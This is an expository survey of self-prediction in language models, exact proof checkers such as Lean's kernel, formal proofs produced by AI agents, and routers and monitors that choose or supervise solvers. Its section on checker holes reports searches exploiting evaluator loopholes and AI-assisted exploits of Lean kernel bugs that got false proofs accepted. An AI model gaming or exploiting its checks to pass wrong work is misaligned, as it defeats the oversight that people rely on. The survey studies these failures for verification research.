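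In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. They tested 12 model configurations, including frontier models, on nine sets of behavioural tests. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated only weakly with their measured behaviour, at 0.24. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with it at 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves at 0.35. The average of other models' measured behaviour, which requires no questions to the model, correlated at 0.53.

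Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, whereas Blandfort and Pawar mostly questioned theirs without such training. That difference can't be the whole explanation, because *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that training gave Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B no advantage over each other in predicting their own behaviour. Each model learned to judge claims about how its answers would change if the prompt were different, but the other model learned to judge the same claims equally well from the same data.

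Other apparent successes have turned out to need no inside information. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels computed from their own hidden states. Simple classifiers that read only the input predicted the labels just as well. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a similar case with sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. A model can infer its own temperature from a sentence it has just written, but a different model can infer it equally well from the same sentence.

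A model's advantage over outsiders in predicting its own behavior is generally larger when models differ more on the thing being predicted. The advantage is large for some details of a model's output, small for which facts it can recall, and absent for whether it will solve a mathematics problem. Blandfort and Pawar's results fit this pattern poorly. In some of their tests of AI agents, almost all of the measurable variation was specific to the model, yet self-prediction was still poor. The models in those tests saw only the opening of a long interaction, so they may have had too little information to simulate the rest.

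A monitor that estimates correctness seems to lose little by using a different model from the solver. On an ordinary mix of questions, a good record of past results and a capable predictor made up for the lack of inside access. On factual questions where models disagree, the loss was a few hundredths of AUROC. Most of these measurements come from models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the disagreement test has not been run on models above 32 billion.

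An engineer can try to get that remaining information without asking the solver to assess itself, either by probing the solver's hidden states or by using a second copy of the solver as the predictor. If simulation explains the self-advantage, the copy has it too, because it has the same weights. A closely related model might have part of it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models explain their own internal workings better than other models do, even when the other models are more capable, and that an outside model's explanations improve the more it resembles the model it explains.

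## What can a solver do when an exact checker catches its mistakes?

Correctness models and abstention gates work with probabilities, so some wrong answers always get through. In formal mathematics, a proof checker can keep them out, and its verdict doesn't depend on how reliable the solver is.

### How a kernel judges a proof

A proof assistant is a program for writing definitions, statements and proofs in a language precise enough for a computer to check. Most recent AI work with proof assistants uses Lean. Its users build proofs with tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this expression". The tactics assemble a proof term, which is a complete record of the logical steps. A small program called the kernel then checks that term against the statement.

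Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives an example in his presentation *Lean*. A number *n* is odd if there is some *k* with *n* = 2*k* + 1, so a proof that 3 is odd has to supply a *k* and show that the equation holds. Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, accepts *k* = 1 but rejects *k* = 2, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. De Moura argues that users need to trust only the kernel, however complicated the software that wrote the proof.

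### What a checker does for a weak solver

Suppose a solver proves a certain theorem in 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is 0.99ⁿ, so for 300 attempts

P(at least one success) = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The solver may be equally confident in all 300 proofs, since the kernel will pick out a valid one. But the attempts must be independent. A solver with the same 1% average might always prove one theorem in a hundred and never the other 99, and then 300 attempts at a theorem would achieve no more than one. The kernel also can't determine whether a theorem is worth 300 attempts, so a controller still has to estimate that from the solver's record.

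The checker has to be extremely accurate. Suppose it passes every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts the solver produces 100 right answers and 9,900 wrong ones, and the checker passes all 100 and about 99 of the 9,900. About half of what it accepts is wrong. In general,

P(right | accepted) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) · *f*)

where *p* is the solver's success rate and *f* is the share of wrong answers that pass. If the solver is right only once in 10,000 attempts, the same checker's acceptances are 99% wrong. Further attempts don't help, because they add right and wrong acceptances in the same proportion. The weaker the solver, the more accurate its checker has to be.

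### Searching with a frozen model

FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, puts an exact checker around a language model whose weights never change. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. One of their problems concerns cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid, with three possible values for each coordinate, where no three points lie on a line. The aim is to find the largest one. A person first writes a program that builds a set by adding points one at a time, and leaves blank the function that decides which point to try next. The search then repeats these steps:

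1. A controller takes two earlier versions of the function from a database, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It puts them in a prompt in order of score, labeled version 0 and version 1, followed by an empty heading for version 2.
3. The language model writes version 2.
4. An evaluator runs the complete program, checks that the resulting set is valid and counts its points. It discards programs that crash, take too long or break the rules.
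5. The database stores the rest with their scores.

The database keeps several separate populations of programs, called islands, so that one early success doesn't take over the whole search. It periodically empties the worse half of the islands and restarts them from programs in the better half.

After about a million samples, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the best earlier construction had 496. It also found rules for packing items into bins that beat standard ones on several test sets. The model received almost no information about its own performance. The labels ranked the two programs but didn't give their scores, and nothing in the prompt identified the model as their author. The database held the whole record of success and failure. FunSearch is therefore one of the clearest cases of a solver that makes discoveries without tracking how well it is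 doing.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the successor to FunSearch, used stronger models that could edit whole files of code, with prompts that usually included earlier programs' scores and the results of running them. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It needed thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions, but the models had also improved, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of including scores in the prompt. In tests on two tasks, removing either the evolving database or the extra context in the prompt made results worse.

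### AlphaProof's forecast of its own search

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, searches for proofs in Lean. For each unfinished proof, its neural network outputs a set of tactics to try next and a value that estimates how promising the position is. A tree search uses both to decide which branch to extend. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, trained the network on about 80 million formal statements, which another model had translated from roughly a million problems in ordinary language. Some translations were wrong, but they were still useful for practice because Lean's kernel checks a proof only against its formal statement.

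At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, after experts had translated them into Lean by hand. A geometry program solved a fourth, bringing the total to 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score. For the hardest problems, which took days, AlphaProof generated many variants of the problem and continued training on them, so its successes and failures changed its weights.

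AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic in training, so its value estimates how many more steps a proof will take. A value of −12 means about twelve more steps. Another prover might finish from the same position in five steps, or never, so its value for that position should be different. AlphaProof's value is therefore a forecast of its own search, learned from its own runs, and it counts as self-information. It isn't a self-model, because the search treats the number as a property of the mathematical position, much as a chess program treats its score as a property of the board. AlphaProof didn't need to judge finished proofs, because a kernel checks them, but it still needed an estimate of its progress to decide where to search.

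### Criticism from outside and from the same model

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (2024), Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati compared an exact checker with a model that checks itself. They tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24 (combine four numbers to make 24), graph colouring, and Blocksworld (rearrange stacks of blocks). A critic examined each answer and could send it back, for up to 15 rounds. The critic was GPT-4 itself in one condition and a program that never makes a mistake in another. The researchers also had GPT-4 try 15 times with no feedback, and counted a success if the program accepted any attempt.

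| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 as critic | Exact checker, pass or fail | 15 attempts, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |

On two of the three tasks, GPT-4 did worse when it criticized its own answers than when it kept its first one, partly because it rejected correct answers. In an earlier Blocksworld experiment by Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, GPT-4 instead accepted 38 of 45 wrong plans. Much of the exact checker's benefit came from allowing more attempts, since retrying without feedback worked about as well as retrying with pass-or-fail feedback. More detailed feedback helped in Blocksworld, where naming the first error in a plan raised the success rate to 87%.

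Kambhampati and colleagues turned these results into a general design, LLM-Modulo, in which a language model proposes plans and outside critics test them. A controller collects the critics' feedback and puts it in the next prompt. On a travel-planning benchmark, the design raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate from 4.4% to 20.6%.

These figures are for GPT-4, and later models soon did better. In late 2024 the same group reported that o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8% of Blocksworld problems in one attempt. By 2026, models were also criticising their own research with some success. After finding a new result about the Riemann zeta function, a Claude model had copies of itself look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. Anthropic reports that it also recommended that a human number theorist validate the work. A Lean version of the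 result later passed comparator, a standard tool for validating formal proofs.

### The formal proofs of 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released several hundred mathematical results from an unreleased model, which *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes as an internal frontier model. The results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean certificate. The conjecture implies that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximations for many optimisation problems. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that apparently no human had yet understood almost any of the released proofs. He quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and its citations often irrelevant. A human referee might well have sent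 such a paper back, but Lean's kernel checks only the formal proof, so the quality of the writing doesn't affect the result.

Some results in the release have no formal version. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes a warning from OpenAI's repository that some of these unformalised results could have issues. A sign error has since led OpenAI to retract three papers, none of which had Lean code.

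Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete proof in Lean in eleven days, with about 13 million lines of code and 29,511 theorems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

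The agents' first attempts failed even though they had a kernel. They lost track of the state of the project, a problem separate from checking proofs, and stopped working together effectively. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, an outside platform that keeps a graph of all the statements and their dependencies so that agents can choose what to prove next. According to Anthropic, this was particularly helpful for agents whose memory of the project degraded as they worked.

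When the platform marked the theorem as proved, the check was still incomplete, because Prove2Me had compiled each proof separately and assumed the statements it relied on. The team then rebuilt everything from source as a single project. Comparator replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel, and nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language, also accepted it. A clean build takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores.

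The third result is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Roughly a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a Lean version of the proof that is 43.1 million lines long. The work exposed 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, besides many misprints and missing conditions. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, found the most substantial problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem and proved that step another way.

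These proofs show how far a solver can go when a kernel catches its mistakes, but not that a solver without self-knowledge could do the same. The Fermat agents ran on a general-purpose model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's results also came from a frontier model. Such models were trained on a great deal of text about language models, and they monitor their own work. About an hour and a half before the Fermat proof was complete, one agent objected to a lemma that another had approved. The agent that had approved it reread its argument, found that it had cancelled a term on the wrong side, recorded the mistake as its own and decided to post a correction.

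The agents were worse at predicting how long their work would take. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major theorem, and they finished it that evening. Another step, estimated at "weeks", took two hours and sixteen minutes. They also underestimated some work, such as a lemma estimated at days whose proof turned out to need a theorem estimated at months. Because the kernel checked every proof, these bad forecasts could waste effort but not make the theorem wrong.

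### When the statement is wrong

A kernel establishes that a proof matches its formal statement. Somebody still has to establish that the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles without complaint:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c*, *n*: if *n* ≥ 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*

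In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This slip would do little harm, because no one could prove the result. Making a statement too easy, for instance by adding a condition that no number satisfies, would be worse, because a solver could prove it at once and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

Comparing the statement of Fermat's theorem with the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, rules out such errors. The classification is harder to check because Mathlib lacks most of the definitions it needs. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, a library that AIs built. AIs also review its code, using a rubric that humans write. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional groups in the list. He considers the fact that Axiom's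 code proves the statement by far the strongest evidence for it. If a definition had left out a real group, the theorem would be false and the agents could not have proved it. This argument does not rule out a definition that is too broad, because a longer list of groups is easier to prove complete.

Buzzard also found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the paper's main theorem.

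One remedy is to separate the two jobs. In the public benchmark run by Lean, new problem statements are carefully reviewed before use, and comparator verifies the solutions automatically. One participant in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) reports that the team behind a 2025 AI formalisation checked the critical Lean statements by hand. Other tools combine the jobs. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how Axiom's prover translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then proves it. If nobody checks the translation, the solver has in effect chosen the statement that the kernel checks its proof against.

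### When the solver finds a hole in the checker

The arithmetic above applies when wrong answers pass at random. A solver that searches for whatever the checker accepts can do much more damage, because it may find a kind of wrong answer that always passes. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) saw this with AlphaEvolve in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. When an evaluator tested a condition at a limited number of points, the search could find functions that satisfied it at those points and violated it in between. This can happen without any intent, because a database that keeps high-scoring programs also keeps those that exploit a loophole. Critics raised the same selection effect against Byrnes's oracle.

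Lean has had loopholes as well. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) presented a very short bogus proof that Lean marked as correct. One of Lean's text functions is supposed to return an empty string when given an extremely distant character position, but the compiled version returned the whole original text. The proof evaluated the same expression both ways and obtained a contradiction, from which any statement follows, including Fermat's theorem. The proof used an option that makes Lean trust its compiler, so the kernel itself was not at fault. Anyone who printed the theorem's axioms would have found an extra one.

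Other bugs were in the kernel. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. According to the Lean team's account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof exploited an error in how the kernel handled certain nested definitions. The team released a fix an hour after receiving a report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) warns that the exploit worked even against comparator. An earlier bug that month, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, did not affect comparator, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026).

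A second, independent kernel is the obvious defence. If two checkers each passed 1% of wrong proofs at random, and their errors were unrelated, only one wrong proof in 10,000 would pass both. But an attacker can write one proof that exploits a flaw in each checker, as Kumar did with the Collatz bug and a separate flaw in nanoda. In August, OpenAI's internal models found another kernel bug, and an OpenAI agent wrote two exploits for it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) records that nanoda rejected both but accepted a false proof based on a different bug.

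Researchers are also trying to verify the checker itself. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a reimplementation of the kernel in Lean, with a proof that parts of it are correct, and the work had already exposed one soundness bug. A checker's rules are more reliably exact than the program that applies them, and solvers are getting better at finding bugs in that program. Still, the bugs described here were specific faults that people could repair within days, whereas a learned verifier's misjudgment usually can't be traced to a single line of code.

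### When yes or no is too little

A proof kernel can reject many attempts without showing whether the solver is getting closer. Romera-Paredes and colleagues avoided this difficulty with FunSearch by choosing problems with a graded score. For example, a cap set of 480 points isn't a record, but it is better than one of 470. They considered theorem proving outside the system's scope because they saw no clear way to score a partial proof.

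The remedy in the Fermat project was to divide the proof. Suppose a proof has ten steps, and the solver gets each one right in a tenth of its attempts. If it has to get them all right at once, it succeeds once in ten billion attempts. If the kernel can check each step separately, each takes about ten attempts, or 100 in all. But someone has to choose the steps, and the kernel can't check whether a lemma will be useful. It also doesn't refute a false lemma on its own, but only rejects each attempted proof. The Claude agents therefore usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. On the last day, one false lemma passed its first review, and a second agent found the counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had reasoned about without computing. The same kind of model made these judgements and wrote the proofs.

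Most tasks have no exact checker. Until recently, even research mathematics largely lacked one. Earlier in 2026, a challenge called First Proof set ten research problems whose answers the organisers had encrypted. OpenAI entered solutions from a model in training. It used exchanges with ChatGPT to help verify them, and for some problems people picked the best of a few attempts. The company's chief scientist thought six of the ten had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians soon pointed to potential holes in at least one of those, Scientific American reported. The magazine described most of the submissions to the challenge as very convincing nonsense that experts would need days to vet. A learned verifier, such as the one used to train DeepSeekMath-V2, can grade proofs in ordinary prose, but it will pass some wrong ones, so the arithmetic of the imperfect checker applies to it.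 The same is true of a doctor who reviews a diagnosis or an editor who checks a report. For these tasks, the solver's accuracy matters again, and someone has to estimate it.

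## Can an outside system learn which solver will succeed on which problem?

Where there is no exact checker, one way to get better answers without improving any solver is to send each problem to whichever of several solvers is most likely to solve it. The system that chooses needs information about each solver's strengths, but the solvers themselves don't.

Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, gave this task its standard form, which later work usually cites in the version he published in 1976. It has five parts:

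- The problem space contains every problem *x* that might arrive.
- The features *f*(*x*) are measurements of a problem, such as its size.
- The algorithm space contains the available solvers.
- The performance measure *p*(*a*, *x*) scores how well solver *a* does on problem *x*, for instance by its speed.
- The selection map *S* takes a problem's features and returns a solver.

The aim, which the research group COSEAL's *Algorithm Selection* page also states as an average over likely problems, is to find

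*S*\* = argmax E[*p*(*S*(*f*(*x*)), *x*)], over all selection maps *S*

The map receives only the features, so it has to send two problems with the same features to the same solver, even if different solvers would suit them. It also has to be learned from experience. *Algorithm Selection for Sorting and Probabilistic Inference* (Guo, 2003) showed that no program can make the best choice in general just from descriptions of the problem and the competing algorithms. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which is named after a different Rice.

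### What a perfect selector would gain

Suppose two types of problem arrive equally often, and two solvers take these times in seconds:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver A | 10 | 1,000 | 505 |
| Solver B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Perfect selector | 10 | 100 | 55 |

B is the single best solver, the one with the best average across all the problems. The bottom row is the virtual best solver, an imaginary solver that matches the fastest real one on each problem. The difference between their averages, 45 seconds, is the most any selector could save per problem on average. Measuring the features also takes time. If it takes 5 seconds per problem, the perfect selector's average rises to 60, and if it takes 45 seconds, selecting saves no time.

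Sending a type 1 problem to B wastes 90 seconds, but sending a type 2 problem to A wastes 900. A selector that is right 90% of the time on each type averages 104.5 seconds, which is slower than always using B, even if computing the features takes no time. It should choose A only when its estimated probability that the problem is type 1 is above about 91%. Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011), in *SATzilla*, object to selectors trained only to pick the fastest solver, because that training treats every wrong choice as equally bad. Their own system predicts how long each solver will take.

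### Predicting running times

SATzilla works on the satisfiability problem (SAT), which asks whether a set of true-or-false variables can be assigned values that meet every condition on a list. Engineers translate many planning, scheduling and verification tasks into SAT. In the 2014 SAT Competition, the best of 35 solvers solved 77% of 300 problems, while choosing the best solver for each problem would have solved 92%.

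The performance of SAT solvers varies widely by type of problem. Xu and colleagues ran seven of them on problems from earlier competitions, with a limit of 1,200 seconds, and kept the problems that at least one could solve. One, Kcnfs06, solved 81% of the randomly generated problems but only 13% of the industrial ones. Another, Eureka, solved 40% of the random problems and 84% of the industrial ones.

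For each solver, they built an empirical hardness model, which predicts running time from features that a program can compute quickly:

log(running time) ≈ *w* · φ(*x*)

Here φ(*x*) is a list of features and products of pairs of features, and *w* is a list of weights fitted to the solver's past runs. The models use a logarithm because run times can range from milliseconds to weeks. If they predict base-10 logarithms of 1.2 for one solver and 2.5 for another, the expected times are about 16 and 316 seconds.

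SATzilla's 2007 version started from 48 features. Some describe the problem, such as the number of conditions per variable. Others come from trial runs of about a second, such as how quickly a simple search reduces the number of unmet conditions. But according to *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012), fewer than five inputs often explain a solver's performance almost as well as the whole set.

Recording runs that hit the time limit as 1,200 seconds would make slow solvers look faster than they are. Xu and colleagues instead used 1,200 seconds as a first guess, fitted the model, and used it to estimate how long those runs would have taken given that they passed the limit. They then refitted the model with these estimates and repeated the process until the estimates converged.

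For a new problem, SATzilla proceeds as follows:

1. It runs one or two solvers for a few seconds, in case the problem is easy. On the random problems, five seconds of a solver called March_dl04 solved nearly half.
2. It computes the features. If this takes more than 60 seconds, it gives up and uses a backup solver.
3. It predicts the running time of each solver in the portfolio.
4. It runs the solver with the shortest predicted time. If that solver crashes, it tries the next.

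The portfolio leaves out some available solvers. Because the predictions are imperfect, removing a solver that the models tend to choose wrongly can improve the overall result.

SATzilla won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition, against more than 30 solvers. In its developers' own test on a mix of all problem types, it averaged 159 seconds, including the time for trial runs and computing features, compared with 389 for the best single solver. It was more than three times as fast as the best single solver on random problems, but only about 23% faster on industrial ones. Computing features for industrial problems took 14 seconds on average and timed out on about one in six.

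The seven solvers ran unmodified, and none received a forecast of its own performance. All the information about their expected performance was in the fitted weights, which describe only particular solvers on particular kinds of problems.

A selector can also work without fitted weights. In *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT*, Nikolić (2011) used a nearest-neighbour method that finds the past problems most similar to the new one and chooses the solver that did best on them. He described it as much simpler than SATzilla and more efficient.

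### Running every solver at once

A parallel portfolio starts all the solvers on the same problem and stops when one finishes, so it doesn't need to predict which solver will succeed. Bernardo Huberman and two colleagues introduced the term "algorithm portfolio" for this strategy in 1997.

If both solvers in the earlier example run at once on two processors, the first to finish takes 10 seconds on type 1 and 100 seconds on type 2. The average wait is 55 seconds, the same as with a perfect selector, but the portfolio uses an average of 110 processor-seconds. If the two solvers share a single processor equally, the average wait is 110 seconds, slightly worse than always using B, but someone would have to measure both solvers before choosing B. In general, *n* solvers that share one processor equally take at most *n* times as long as the fastest would alone on any problem.

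The portfolio needs a way to tell when a solver has succeeded. For SAT this is easy when the answer is yes, because a program can check the proposed setting of the variables against every condition. But if 20 language models give different answers to a medical question, the first to finish may be wrong. Running every solver avoids having to pick one in advance, but without a checker we still have to choose among their answers.

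### Cascades and routers for language models

Early work on choosing between language models mostly involved two models, a small cheap one and a large expensive one. FrugalGPT, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, is a cascade in which the cheap model answers first and a separate program scores the answer. If the score is high enough, the user gets that answer. Otherwise the question goes to a more expensive model. Suppose the cheap model costs 1 unit per question and the expensive one 20. If the scorer accepts 70% of the cheap model's answers, the average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 units. The cascade costs less than always using the expensive model if the scorer accepts more than 5% of the answers, but its accuracy depends on how well the scorer distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones.

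A router chooses a model before any has answered, which avoids generating answers that won't be used. RouteLLM (2024) learned to make this choice from preference data, which record which of two answers people liked better. Many later routers use the question alone to estimate each model's chance of answering correctly, then pick the model with the highest chance. This amounts to having a correctness model for each solver.

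Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, compared ten such systems on 21 datasets and 33 models. One of their tests used 20 models of about 7 billion parameters each. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average accuracies:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.79% |
| Best single model | 68.01% |
| Best router (Avengers) | 71.94% |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.10% |
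| Perfect selector | 91.64% |

The best router gained about 4 points over the best single model, which is about 17% of what a perfect selector would gain. Another router, RouterDC, scored 61.33%, below the best single model. The good routers did almost as well as a rule that sends all questions from one dataset to the same model (fourth row), so they may have learned little more than how to tell mathematics from code. When at most three of the 20 models could answer a question, Avengers chose one of those models only 24.6% of the time.

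A second test used 13 leading models with very different prices, and GPT-5 was the best single model. The best routers raised average accuracy by up to 4%, or matched GPT-5 at up to 31.7% lower cost. Some methods, including FrugalGPT, had trouble saving money without losing accuracy. OpenRouter, a commercial service, scored 24.7% below GPT-5, but it chose from its own pool of models, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

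### Why different routers do equally well

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, tested 21 routers on five benchmarks. The best scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect selector. The highest average accuracy was 77.01%, and a nearest-neighbour router, which works much like Nikolić's portfolio, scored 76.95%.

The routers often chose different models, in some pairs on as many as 70% of the questions, but when two routers disagreed, each made the better choice about as often as the other. They all favoured the models with the best overall record, which works on most questions but fails on those that only a few models can answer. These questions accounted for 53% to 81% of the shortfall, depending on the benchmark, and the routers picked models for them in much the same proportions as for any others.

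More training data did not help much. Lu and colleagues increased one training set from about 23,000 questions to 302,000, used a larger network to process the questions, and trained that network for routing. Together, these changes raised the average accuracy of eight routers by 1.24 points to 69.38%, which was still 13.27 points below a perfect selector. The nearest-neighbour router also scored 69.38% with the same data and larger network but no extra training.

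Part of the shortfall may not be real, because a perfect selector gets credit for lucky guesses. If 20 models guess at random on questions with four options, at least one will be right 99.7% of the time. A perfect selector would get that score, but no real router could expect more than 25%. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) argues that the usual estimates of perfect routing have this bias, which statisticians call the optimizer's curse. Lu and colleagues checked for it by running each of nine models ten times per question and counting a model as correct only if most of its runs were. The perfect selector's score fell from 82.7% to 81.7%, which left about 93% of the gap. Luck that varies between runs therefore explains little of the shortfall on that benchmark, though this check can't remove the luck of a model that makes the same correct guess every time.

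Lu and colleagues think that routers need more than the question, for example the beginning of each model's attempt. SATzilla already used something similar in its one-second trial runs. Xiao and colleagues' work on correctness models also supports the idea, since their predictors improved a great deal when given the solver's response. But partial attempts take computation, and a router that starts every model on every question is close to being a parallel portfolio.

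### The GPT-5 router

Routing came into wide public use in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. This resembles SOFAI, a research architecture in which a separate module chooses between fast and slow solvers. The router's choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models themselves, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. The company planned to combine these capabilities in a single model soon.

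Some users complained that the routing was opaque and unreliable, and some suspected OpenAI of using it to send costly requests to cheaper models. The technology site The Decoder reported that OpenAI responded by letting users choose models themselves again.

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to its low-cost Go plan, according to a release note quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. These users now got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected a reasoning model themselves, while Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, drawing on WIRED's reporting, gives two likely reasons. The first is that the router had reduced the number of daily users, according to an unnamed source,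 because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. The second is that reasoning is expensive, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the router raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. OpenAI's own explanation was that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience.

The router also sent conversations with signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them. Free and Go users lost this function too. OpenAI justified the change by pointing out that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks.

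Since then, OpenAI has moved more of the choice to the user. In March 2026, paid users got a menu of Instant, Thinking and Pro, with automatic switching as a setting behind a "Configure" button, according to a copy of the release notes in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). In August, OpenAI began using one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for both quick answers and deeper reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers, who set the amount of thinking with a slider. Free users got a smaller model, Luna, with a "Think" button that gives Luna more time but doesn't move the user to Sol, as iGeeksBlog's *ChatGPT gets a GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning slider as Luna expands free chats* explains. When GPT-6 began to reach every tier in October (Moon, 2026, *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*), users still picked models from a list, according to OpenAI's release notes (2026). In the company's Work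 product, default presets pair a model with a level of effort.

The August design is close to the single model OpenAI had promised, except that a person sets the effort. The choice between solvers becomes a choice of reasoning budget for one solver, still made outside the model.

The reported reasons for the rollback have little to do with bad predictions, so it isn't good evidence that outside selection doesn't work. A router could identify every question on which reasoning would help and still lose users. Suppose reasoning raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to 85% but takes two minutes, while the fast model takes three seconds. A router that maximises accuracy will choose reasoning, but many people with a casual question would prefer the quick answer. In Rice's terms, the problem may have been the performance measure rather than the selection map. The rollback shows that the measure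 has to include the user's time and the company's costs, which can weigh differently for free and paying users. It doesn't show how well the router predicted which questions needed more thought, because usage and cost figures don't measure that.

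## What capability is lost when a solver cannot monitor itself?

A router makes its choice before the work starts, but an outside module can also supervise a solver throughout the work. Measuring what the solver loses under such supervision would require running it under two conditions with the same total computation, first monitoring itself, then with its self-monitoring somehow switched off and an outside module doing all the monitoring. Three recent systems, SOFAI-LM, Meta-R1 and CoT²-Meta, come close to the second condition, but they add a monitor to an ordinary language model that can still check its own work. Their results therefore mostly measure what the monitor adds.

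### Sending a checker's errors back to the solver

SOFAI-LM has a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a module that supervises both. Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, tested it on graph colouring and on fixing bugs in code. In graph colouring, the solver has to colour the points of a network with a limited number of colours, so that no two connected points match. The fast model proposes a colouring, and a program computes

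*C* = connections whose ends have different colours / all connections

If 3 of a network's 12 connections join points of the same colour, *C* is 0.75. Whenever *C* is below 1, the module lists the clashing pairs and the fast model tries again, up to 15 times in the main tests. If the fast model still fails or stops improving, the module passes the problem to the reasoning model. For debugging, the module runs the repaired code on hidden tests and returns a test that failed.

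The fast model was Granite 3.3 8B with its reasoning mode off, and the slow one was an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1. The success rates were:

| Task | SOFAI-LM | Reasoning model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, 25 points | 42% | 2% |
| Debugging, Python | 70% | 37% |
| Debugging, C++ | 73% | 40% |

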